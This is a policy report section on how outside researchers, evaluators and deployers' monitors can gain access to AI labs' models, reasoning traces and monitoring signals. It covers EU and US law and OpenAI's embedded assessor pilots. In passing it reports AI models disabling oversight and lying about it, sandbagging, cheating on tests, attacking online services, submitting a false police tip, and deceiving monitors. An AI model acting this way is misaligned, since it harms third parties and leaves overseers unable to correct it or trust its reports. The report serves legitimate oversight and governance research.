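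The policies they reviewed date from the era of GPT-4 and Claude 2. By the time the brief came out, OpenAI had responded by extending its protection to some research on model safety, and Anthropic had started paying for reports of ways around its safeguards. But labs' newer defences against distillation have made the technical half of the proposal more urgent. A researcher studying whether models explain themselves honestly may have to send thousands of requests of the kind Anthropic's filters block.

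A safe harbour would protect someone who finds a flaw in how a lab hides its models' reasoning, but it wouldn't oblige the lab to hand over anything, so the billing company's monitor would still get no traces. Labs could adopt it easily, though, and it doesn't need the portal or the regulator that Article 40 depends on. That regulator has 49 applications to process.

### What a rule for labs could borrow

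Much of Article 40 would transfer well to AI labs, starting with its rule that a coordinator, rather than the platform, decides on requests for data. A coordinator has no product to protect and no need for the data. The closest comparison is the public-data route, where platforms still process the applications and the complaints are much like those about the old voluntary schemes. The comparison isn't clean, because the coordinators had approved few or no requests themselves. But they must explain their refusals, which is how the TikTok team learned which five conditions it had to fix.

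The procedure holds platforms to stricter rules than any labs now face. A platform that objects to a request must do so within 15 days, on one of two grounds, and offer an alternative that would serve the same purpose. The coordinator then has to consider whether the claimed vulnerability is real, how likely and severe the harm would be, and whether the proposed safeguards already deal with it. If a lab had to answer those questions about a hosted monitor, it would have to explain how a single rounded score could reveal a trace, rather than just say it was worried about distillation.

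Tying access to a stated risk also usefully limits what outsiders can ask for. A researcher studying reward hacking in coding agents would need reasoning traces and tool logs from coding sessions, but not medical conversations. The EU's experience shows that this can go wrong if the company decides whether a request qualifies, or if researchers have to name data they don't know exists. Labs could reduce the second problem by publishing a catalogue of the signals they compute for each model. An entry might list a deception probe run on internal coding agents and its false-alarm rate, without revealing how the probe works. Outsiders could then ask for the probe's scores, and a parity rule would be easier to enforce because everyone would know what the lab's own monitors receive.

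The timetable would need to change even for researchers. If an application took 80 working days and then went through every stage of dispute, the lab could retire the model before the application was settled. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack before METR could run it. A lab should therefore have to preserve the relevant records, and ideally the model, from the day someone applies.

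### Monitors are not researchers

Article 40 of the DSA serves people who study a platform's past data and publish their findings for the public. The firm watching the billing agent works for a paying client, keeps its findings confidential and has to act within minutes. It would fail several of the DSA's conditions, and most of those conditions, rather than the firm, would have to change.

| Condition for a vetted researcher | Why a hired monitor fails it | What would suit a monitor |
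|---|---|---|
| Belongs to a research organisation | It is a business | Proven competence, with published error rates |
| Independent of commercial interests | It earns its living from monitoring | Independent of the lab, with no models of its own to train |
| Asks for specific data for one project | It needs every run, including the harmless ones | Standing approval, limited to agents whose owners hired it |
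| Publishes its results free of charge | Its findings concern a client's private business | Reports to the client, and of serious incidents to a regulator |
| Studies systemic risks in the EU | It looks for any unsafe behaviour by one company's agents | Stated categories of unsafe behaviour |

The monitor would need fewer privacy checks than a researcher, because its own client supplied most of the data in the traces. A regulator would mainly need to check whether the monitor can keep the lab's secrets, which it could do once per firm, with regular inspections, instead of once per project.

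Public benefit is a weaker argument for giving access to monitors than to researchers. Society gains when researchers publish evidence that a platform harms children, so it is reasonable for the platform to bear much of the cost. When a monitor catches a bad invoice, its client gains most and can pay for the computing. The public has more at stake if the agent runs a hospital's records or a power grid, so labs could have a stronger duty in those cases.

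Speed matters in ending access as well as in granting it. A coordinator can take its time dealing with a researcher who has broken the rules, since a delayed paper harms few people. If a lab cut off a monitoring firm overnight, every agent the firm was watching would have to stop or continue with a monitor that could see less. The lab needs a way to end access within minutes if a firm is leaking traces, but in any other case it should keep providing the signals until someone independent has ruled on the dispute.

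## What access does the law already require?

No law now in force gives the billing company's monitor a right to the agent's reasoning trace, log-probabilities or activations. Legislators in Europe and the United States have written rules for evaluators who test models, regulators who investigate accidents and companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm that watches a running agent for a paying client benefits from these rules only indirectly.

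| Rule | Who gets something | What they get | When | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | A duty to keep the logs they already control | From December 2027 or August 2028 | Mainly national authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 25(4) | Makers of high-risk systems | Information and technical access, by contract | Same | Mainly national authorities |
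| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Firms that build on a model | Documents about the model | Since August 2025 | The European Commission, since August 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | Independent evaluators | The model, its reasoning and sometimes its internals | Before and after release | The Commission, for labs that sign |
| California's SB 53 | The public and state officials | Published safety plans, incident reports | Since January 2026 | The state's attorney general |
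| New York's RAISE Act | The public and state officials | Much the same | From January 2027 | The state's attorney general |

### High-risk systems in the EU

The AI Act regulates AI according to the risk of its use. Most of its duties fall on high-risk systems, which include those used in eight sensitive areas, such as employment and law enforcement, and those built into regulated products such as medical devices. The Act has no separate category for agents, but the European Commission considers them subject to both the rules for AI systems and the rules for the models inside those systems. An estimate made while the Commission was preparing the Act was that 85 per cent of AI systems would carry no obligations, and the billing agent is almost certainly one of these.

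An agent that screens job applications is different, because employment is on the list. Suppose a software firm builds a screening agent on a lab's model and sells it to an employer. Under the Act, the employer is the deployer, the lab is the provider of the model, and the software firm is the provider of the system. To avoid confusing the two providers, this report calls the software firm the system maker.

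The Act divides oversight between the system maker and the employer. The system maker must design the agent so that it records events automatically and people can interpret its output, notice anomalies and stop it. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to assign trained people with the authority to oversee the agent, monitor how it operates, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the employer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must tell the system maker and the authorities and stop using the agent.

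None of this applies yet, and by the time it does, employers may be running agents on models that no one has trained yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, moved the date for systems in the sensitive areas from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date for regulated products is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

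### Can a deployer comply without the lab's data?

Suppose the screening agent rejects a woman whose CV has a two-year gap. The tool log shows that it opened the CV, compared it with the job description and gave a score of 41 out of 100. If the model marked her down because it guessed that she had been on maternity leave, the rejection may be unlawful. If it did so because she lacked a licence the job requires, the rejection was fair. The reasoning trace might show which reason applied. On this argument, the law requires the employer to oversee the agent, but the lab holds the trace the employer needs to do so.

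*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes the same problem for system makers. They must keep their systems' logs, but a company that uses a model through an API typically can't see the model-level logs.

But the law requires less than this argument claims. Article 26 requires employers to keep logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control", and to monitor the agent according to the system maker's instructions. If those instructions are to compare rejection rates for different groups every month, an employer can comply without reading any traces. The comparison might even reveal discrimination better than the traces would, since a model can mark applicants down for a gap without writing that it did so.

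The argument is more convincing about the law's purpose. The overseer can't tell from statistics whether a particular applicant was treated fairly, and the statistics arrive after the rejections have gone out. The law's wording also discourages deployers from asking for traces. An employer has to suspend the agent when it has reason to suspect a risk, so an employer that sees less will have to suspend it less often.

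It is also unclear whether encrypted reasoning on the employer's disk counts as a log under the employer's control. Even if it does, keeping the reasoning for six months would help an investigator only if the lab agreed to decrypt it.

### What a model's supplier owes

The system maker has a better claim on the lab than the employer does. The European Commission's *Article 25*, which shows the text as amended in July, requires the maker of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance", so that the maker can comply with the Act. The amendments added AI models to the list of things supplied, so labs are clearly covered. Neither the employer nor its monitoring firm can invoke the article unless the employer builds the screening agent itself. The employer then counts as the system's provider, which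 gives it heavier duties but also a claim on the lab.

Schnurr argues that a system maker can request only what is necessary for a specific duty under the Act, and that it can ask a supplier to reveal more if the supplier's component does more to shape the system's risks. That should favour access to signals from the model, since the model shapes an agent's behaviour more than any other component. For logs, he suggests that suppliers disclose whether they keep any, and share the relevant ones when the system maker suspects a risk or needs them to monitor the product after sale. This would be useful after an incident, but a live monitor needs access before anyone suspects a risk, because it is meant to detect risks as they arise.

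A lab could limit what it owes by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms. Another part of Article 25 applies when someone turns a company's general-purpose system into a high-risk one. The company must help the new provider, including with technical access for testing, unless it clearly ruled out that use. Schnurr wants the same exception to apply to suppliers under the written agreement, unless their own conduct, such as advertising the model for recruitment, shows that they accepted the use. He would also limit the duty to companies with a direct contract, so a system maker that rents Claude through Amazon would have to ask Amazon, which would ask Anthropic.

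Trade secrets are another possible limit. The clause in Article 25 that protects them refers to paragraphs 2 and 3, but the duty to make a written agreement is in paragraph 4, and paragraph 3 doesn't require anyone to share information. This may be a numbering mistake. To protect trade secrets under paragraph 4, a lab would have to rely on the Act's preamble, which guides courts but doesn't bind them.

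Schnurr suggests that suppliers report the most sensitive information to a regulator or a trusted third party, who would check it and pass on only the assurance. Article 25 doesn't provide for this, but he thinks a contract could arrange for the third party. A monitoring firm with a hosted monitor would fit that role well. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms, and a clause on hosted monitors would give small system makers something they could never negotiate alone. Microsoft, a CERRE member, supported the project and sells access to OpenAI's models, so it would gain from Schnurr's narrower readings, though he presents the views as his own.

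The duty that already applies to labs is much weaker. Article 53 makes them give documents to firms that build on their models. The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the contents, including the model's intended tasks, licence, maximum input size and types of training data. Nothing on the list concerns a particular run. The list includes the architecture and number of parameters, which labs have tried hard to conceal, but the duty is subject to trade secret protection. The Commission's *General FAQ* adds that the information should let these firms understand the model's limitations and meet their own obligations. A firm could cite this when asking how often the lab's reasoning summaries leave out something important.

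Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding information, getting access to models and ordering recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. Article 92 of the Act also lets it appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. The Commission lacked this kind of explicit authority when the court annulled its monitoring trustee for Microsoft. The power is for checking compliance and investigating serious risks, so an expert could use it to examine how a model reasons, but not to watch an employer's agents every day.

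### The Code of Practice

Labs with the most capable models have further duties, and most have chosen to show compliance through a voluntary code, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers "systemic" risks, including cyberattacks and the loss of human control over a model. The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon among the signatories, and xAI has signed only this chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot are not on the list.

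The Code requires signatories to monitor their models for systemic risks after release. One method it suggests is for the lab itself to monitor what outsiders can't see, such as "hidden chains-of-thought".

Outsiders get something too. To support monitoring after release, signatories promise "an adequate number of independent external evaluators" free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
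- that version's chains of thought, if available;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, and its chains of thought if available.

The lab can provide this access through an interface, on its premises or on its own hardware. It has to publish its criteria for choosing evaluators, and may not train on their tests without permission. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days. That is close to the safe harbour that Klyman and colleagues proposed for researchers.

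A monitoring firm might qualify as an independent evaluator, since the Code requires only that an evaluator not depend on the lab and allows it to have other paying clients. But the Code is most naturally read as letting evaluators see the model's reasoning in their own tests, not in customers' runs, so the firm still couldn't read the billing agent's trace. It could use its tests to measure how much a monitor loses by reading summaries instead of raw traces, which outsiders have so far been unable to do with closed models.

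Evaluators can ask for more access before a model is released. The Code's signatories must let qualified outsiders test each model, with access "as appropriate" to activations, logits (the raw scores behind log-probabilities) and chains of thought. These evaluators should also get enough computing power and time. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

There are two exceptions. A lab can do without outside evaluators if it looked for qualified ones early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risks. A lab can also skip both outside evaluators and the access after release if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The second exception makes sense for a cheaper version of an existing model, but companies may well choose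 cheap models for most of their agents.

Signatories must also report serious incidents to the AI Office. They have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. The reports must include the chain of events and, later, an analysis of the cause, and labs must keep their documentation for at least five years. The Code asks labs to keep records in advance because information can be lost or overwritten before they know about an incident. METR had trouble with missing times in the Hugging Face transcripts, which shows why labs need to keep such records.

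The Code provides one possible route to access for a deployer's live monitor. Its examples of safety measures include "offering tools for other actors to use" against systemic risks. A lab could offer hosted monitors and count them towards its compliance, but it could also choose another measure from the list instead.

### What counts as appropriate access?

The Code's glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. It doesn't specify which signals an evaluator should get under that definition, and it doesn't define "adequate".

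Charnock and colleagues try to fill the gap with three access levels, one for each standard in the definition.

| Level | What evaluators get | Standard in the Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access and minimal information | Best practice | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Grey-box access and substantial information | State of the art | A large jump in capability |
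| AL3 | White-box access and comprehensive information | More innovative methods | A step change, or a release that depends on the results |

Minimal information includes the system prompt and a list of the lab's safeguards. At the next level, evaluators also learn the thresholds and error rates of the lab's chain-of-thought monitors. At the highest level, they can test the safety classifiers directly and read transcripts of the lab's attempts to break them. Charnock and colleagues count reading the raw chain of thought as black-box access, so even an AL1 evaluator could see more than a paying customer.

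The levels would make negotiations easier, because a lab and an evaluator could agree on "AL2" instead of arguing over every signal. But they are a proposal, and the Commission isn't bound by them. They also inherit a problem from the Code, which defines best practice as what providers of these models accept as best. If all the labs gave evaluators very little access, that could become best practice, so someone other than the labs has to decide when the standard should rise.

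### California and New York

American state laws rely mainly on disclosure. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, places most of its duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a report that covers the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects whistleblowers, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

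One kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The law doesn't cover similar deception of a customer's monitor. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so the billing agent's errors would fall far below these thresholds.

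New York's RAISE Act, amended to align more closely with California's SB 53, takes effect in January 2027. It sets a shorter, 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. Neither law requires a lab to hire outside evaluators, give them any particular signal, or let a customer's monitor connect. A lab that involved no outsiders could still comply with SB 53 by publishing that fact.

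*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report with Scott Singer as lead writer, examines whether officials can check what the labs publish. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and on government bodies to verify their claims. The report calls on California to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The state also has to decide which companies the rules should cover, how detailed their plans must be and which incident reports to examine first. These decisions will matter beyond California because Illinois has adopted a similar framework.

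Verification is the right priority, because an official who reads only a company's summary of an incident is in much the same position as a monitor that reads only a summary of a trace. But better verification would still serve the state. Deployers would benefit if officials published what they learned, such as a model's tendency to hide failed tests, but they would not get a live signal.

### Proposals in Congress

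Congress was considering three proposals in early December 2026, none of which is law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months.

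Transformer's account describes no right for a deployer's monitor in any of the three. The SAFE AI draft could still help such monitors. If a lab had to pay when a customer's agent broke into a stranger's computer, it would have a financial reason to let the customer's monitor detect the attack before it happens.

### Accountability without a record

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter argue that unmonitorable AI undermines accountability. They start from incidents in 2026, including a May attack by OpenAI's agents on the software service RubyGems and a false tip that Anthropic's agents submitted to a real police department.

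The existing rules support their concern. An incident report has to explain what caused the incident, and investigators of both the Hugging Face attack and the Mythos 5 incident relied on written reasoning to find the cause. Under the Code, evaluators get chains of thought only "if available". A lab that releases a model that seldom reasons in text can therefore give them very little without breaching the Code.

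However, the law often makes a manufacturer pay for a defective product regardless of what anyone intended, and the SAFE AI draft might allow something similar for AI. Victims could then be compensated even if no one ever learned why the agent acted as it did. But compensation comes after the harm, and without an explanation neither the lab nor its customers can tell whether the next version will cause the same harm.

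### Cost, timing and liability

Extending these rules to live monitors would cost labs money. Schnurr warns that suppliers could be overwhelmed by broad or speculative requests, which would also delay legitimate ones. He� also warns that some suppliers might stop serving high-risk fields such as medicine. Charnock and colleagues note that the staff who can set up secure access may be few and busy.

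The staff time a lab needs depends on how it provides access. Suppose 2,000 of its customers run high-risk systems and each makes one request a year. At four hours a request, the lab needs 8,000 hours, or about five full-time employees, which is very few for a company of OpenAI's size. If every request required a month of negotiation and custom engineering, the lab would need well over a hundred. A standard interface for monitors would keep most requests to about four hours.

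A second objection is that legislators don't yet know what to require. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective policies, while waiting can leave society exposed to serious risks. The EU has already postponed its high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Legislators could avoid this dilemma by using the statute to settle whether a customer's monitor gets anything at all, since that question won't change with the next model, and leaving the list of signals to guidance that officials can revise.

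Liability may worry companies more than either. A trace in which a model plans a break-in is useful evidence for the victim's lawyer. The Code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a court could still order a lab to produce the trace. Deployers also take on risk, because once a monitor has flagged a run, they can no longer say they had no reason to suspect a problem. A monitoring firm that received every trace might be sued for missing a plan in one of them. Its contract can limit its liability to its client, but not necessarily to others harmed by the agent.

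## How much access have labs given outside evaluators?

Because the law leaves much to contracts and goodwill, outside evaluators mostly get the access a lab chooses to give them. Until 2026 this usually meant a few weeks with a model that was almost ready for release. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-level access. The terms of OpenAI's first pilots, which came out in November, provide for much less access than that.

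### Testing a nearly finished model

In 2024 Apollo Research tested OpenAI's reasoning model o1. In one test, o1 disabled an oversight mechanism, then denied doing so in a follow-up interview. Apollo had no access to the model's reasoning, so it asked o1 to summarise its own thinking. Those summaries are weak evidence, both because o1 had just lied and because OpenAI warned in its report on the model that they might not be faithful.

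Access improved over the next year. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) reports that OpenAI gave assessors the final launch candidates for o3 as well as early checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that in later tests several organisations could read the raw chain of thought, which helped them identify scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Testers in biology and cybersecurity also got versions with fewer safeguards.

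The contracts gave OpenAI a lot of control over what these assessors could publish. Excerpts that the company released in November 2025 show that the outputs of unreleased models were confidential, including work that assessors produced with them. Assessors needed OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and even the contract terms were confidential. OpenAI offered to pay all its assessors, whatever they found, though some declined.

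Brundage and colleagues reviewed the field as of December 2025 and found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. Their tests focused on what a model could do at a single point in time, and few examined how a company managed risk or whether its safeguards worked. Companies also frequently updated their systems without letting outsiders reassess them.

METR (2026) had generous access by the standards of the old approach when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, all through an API, and answered a questionnaire about its safety claims. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up, and its estimate of the model's ability depended heavily on how it treated the cheating. METR signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams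 had to approve its post.

Evaluators could already read a model's raw reasoning through an API, without entering OpenAI's offices. But an API doesn't show which training tasks taught a model to cheat, or how that model behaves when the lab's own staff use it.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how much confidence an audit can justify. Many of these researchers work for organisations that assess labs, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, so they have an interest in deeper audits.

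| Level | Typical length | Access | What the auditor can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks | Several versions of one system through an API, with some internal information | Some mistakes in the company's claims about that system |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, internal documents, staff interviews and some continuous monitoring | Mistakes in the company's wider practices too |
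| AAL-3, high | Years | White-box access, and authority to examine any area of concern | Subtler mistakes, and possibly deliberate deception |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditor |

When Brundage and colleagues wrote in January 2026, AAL-1 was the highest level anyone had reached. One of the first examples was METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The two highest levels aren't feasible yet.

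The levels are useful because even a good audit can mislead people. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error. An auditor might correctly find that a lab controls its public model well, even though the lab also has a much riskier internal model with wider permissions. The lab might also add a new tool or relax a filter the week after the audit. Readers could see from a published level how many of these possibilities the auditor had ruled out.

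They also cite financial auditing as a warning, because firms that earned most of their revenue from a few large clients missed the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. AI evaluators depend on labs for access as well as money, so even an evaluator who takes no payment could lose the next project by upsetting the lab.

### The September pledges

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during the company's own testing, so testing the model just before release could not have prevented the attack. OpenAI gave METR access only after the attack. METR's team consisted of two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research.

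Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why evaluators need to be inside a lab earlier. A misaligned model could do serious damage while the lab uses it internally, for example by corrupting the training of its successor. The risk also depends on the lab's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the lab runs agents. Models that recognise a test may behave better during it. Apollo concludes that evaluators need access equivalent to an employee's.

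Two labs had made promises along these lines by the time Apollo published this on 29 September. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the first to pledge independent embedded evaluators with employee-level access. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded with a similar pledge on 12 September. By then, details of the Hugging Face attack had alarmed the field and drawn public attention to the risk of catastrophe, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

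OpenAI published its principles for assessors ten days after Altman's pledge. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) explains that they rest on two definitions. A safety claim is a specific statement about a model that evidence can test. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of an activity, such as training a model or letting staff use it. It must also state its assumptions and the remaining risk.

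OpenAI wanted outsiders to check whether the evidence in its safety cases is sound and whether its teams followed the conditions they had set. They would also check whether its training rewards deception, reward hacking or getting around restrictions. Other assessors would test its safeguards with grey-box access, or test how agents behave around access controls and sandboxes under realistic conditions. Labs would get time to fix problems before assessors published their findings, and could request redactions.

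These questions are well chosen, and a tester with only API access could not answer the one about training. But whether assessors can answer them depends on which records OpenAI lets them see.

### What OpenAI's pilots provide

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table combines OpenAI's descriptions, as Mowshowitz quotes them, with statements by the assessors.

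| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures its monitors missed | Judge how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Use models' internals to monitor and debug training |
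| Time and people | Six people for four months | Two assessments, the second agreed only in outline | Six weeks from early December, with staff whom OpenAI approves | A group of interpretability researchers |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | Checkpoints from that one run | A handful, including at least one internal-only model | Models in training |
| Evidence | Training data, evaluation results, records of changes to training, and behaviour that monitors flagged | Samples of training and evaluation runs, and monitoring records | Raw reasoning, many past transcripts, selected tests and safety cases | Model internals, analysed on Goodfire's own platform |

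Outsiders could not have obtained most of this evidence through OpenAI's API. Still, Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

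In two respects the terms are much better for assessors than the contracts OpenAI described in 2025.

| | Published 2025 contract terms | Apollo's pilot | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the report | OpenAI must approve it in writing | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information |
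| Explaining the limits | The contract itself is confidential | Apollo can explain the conditions and how redactions affect its conclusions | Transluce can say whether restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

Apollo Research calls its right to describe the limits of its work "meta-transparency" and considers it essential. It plans two reports, one on what training rewards and the other on testing, internal use and detection, and will list the questions it couldn't answer. A reader who knows that Apollo never saw the internal tool logs can discount a reassuring conclusion about them.

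Redactions can still weaken a report badly by removing the evidence behind a finding. If an assessor wrote that a model hid its intentions in a test, and OpenAI removed the transcript, readers, including other researchers, couldn't check the assessor's interpretation.

Transluce also can't publish results about internal-only models, although such a model was behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The billing company would lose little from this rule because its agent runs on a released model, but the public loses more, since a lab's most dangerous model may be one it has decided not to sell.

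OpenAI doesn't pay Transluce, but it covers the computing costs and provides devices and desks. If the two disagree about access or redactions, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also get the unredacted findings. The committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing, though Transluce describes it as independent and it may well be willing to overrule the executives.

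Goodfire's pilot is the least like an audit. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who will use the findings to improve safety, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and on cooling-off periods. Such rules seem necessary when a lab might buy the company assessing it.

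### What it takes to test a claim

Apollo's pilot tests four claims about subversion, which here means a model secretly undermining its developer's control over it or over its successors. OpenAI has offered Apollo some of the evidence in the table below, and a thorough test would probably require the rest.

| Claim | Access a test needs |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, the rules for scoring them, and checkpoints from before and after each change |
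| Strong tests do not provoke subversion | The model with and without safeguards, its raw reasoning, and freedom to write new tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | A complete list of internal runs, with tool logs and reasoning |
| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Raw traces from runs with known misbehaviour, and the monitors that read them |

The claim about internal use is especially hard to establish, because it requires evidence that something never happened. Suppose Apollo reads 3,000 randomly chosen internal runs, would recognise any attempt at subversion, and finds none. If one run in 1,000 contained an attempt, the chance of missing them all would be

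(1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Apollo could then be fairly confident that attempts occurred in fewer than one run in 1,000. But if OpenAI's agents had completed ten million runs, they could still have made thousands of attempts.

Reviewing the cases that OpenAI's monitors flagged is more efficient than sampling, but it can't reveal the cases the monitors missed. To search for those, Apollo would have to run its own monitor over the whole record, which takes a lot of computing power.

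Apollo's staff have also proposed a set of claims for testing a lab's monitors, starting with coverage, capability and trust. Each of these three calls for different access:

- **Coverage.** To check that monitors run wherever the lab uses agents, an evaluator needs a list of all the lab's agents and an independent way to check it, such as records of computing use.
- **Capability.** To check that monitors would catch a dangerous agent, the evaluator has to insert staged attacks and follow the alerts until they reach a person. The lab's staff must not know which attacks are staged, or they may respond faster than usual.
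- **Trust.** To check that the monitors themselves are reliable, the evaluator needs their prompts and settings, and permission to run a different company's model on the same transcripts.

METR already had part of this access when it tested OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has preliminarily agreed to a second assessment of its monitors.

A firm that monitors customers' agents could use the results of such tests even without access to the lab. If an evaluator showed that a monitor that reads reasoning traces usually missed a certain kind of staged attack, the firm could look for that attack in its tool logs instead.

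### Talking to employees

Evaluators can't tell from records alone which records are missing, but employees can sometimes tell them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews "help you find your blind spots". She said only two of the four organisations seemed to have real permission to talk to staff, and none could read the company's internal Slack messages.

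Apollo may talk freely only to employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

The rule on confirmation has a sensible purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken about a project on another team. The rule on contacts is harder to defend, because an employee who thinks a manager is hiding a problem would have to tell OpenAI that she was talking to the evaluators. She might keep quiet instead, and the evaluators would not know that they had missed anything.

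Employees had recent reason to be cautious. On 9 October, five weeks before it announced the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (October 2026), the company said they had broken its policies on sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him the problem was how he communicated with METR, and he replied that talking to METR was his job.

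OpenAI says the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and outsiders can't tell which account is right without seeing the messages. Koch (2026), who helps AI whistleblowers and so isn't neutral, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the firings show the danger of letting AI companies regulate themselves. Whichever account is right, staff will write to METR less if they believe a badly worded message can get them fired. The three researchers said in a letter that they feared open disagreement about safety had already suffered.

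OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with outside assessors over time. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

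OpenAI has a fair case for limiting access to Slack, where employees discuss their health and their colleagues as well as their models. It could still let evaluators use a company computer to search the channels about a particular training run, with the same protections as a secure room for reading traces. Messages from the week a monitor raised an alarm would show how staff responded, which the monitor's own records might not.

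### Anthropic, Google and Meta

Anthropic made its pledge before OpenAI did, and it too had already given outside evaluators some access. In September 2025 it gave Apollo Research an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo found that the model sometimes deliberately underperformed and often showed signs of recognising tests. Also in 2025, METR reviewed the sabotage report, examining Anthropic's reasoning about risk as well as a model.

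In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to NPR, the assessment describes a significant acceleration in model development. The finding worried people who fear that AI could soon build its own successors without human help, and it led to calls for regulation. An outsider with only API access could not have assessed the speedup, because it depends on how a company's researchers work.

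This also shows that outside evaluators can publish conclusions that are awkward for a lab. It is less clear how much employee-level access Anthropic will grant in practice, because the pledge describes an aim, and who can read what depends on the details of a contract. Transluce's list of terms would be a good model for Anthropic's evaluators.

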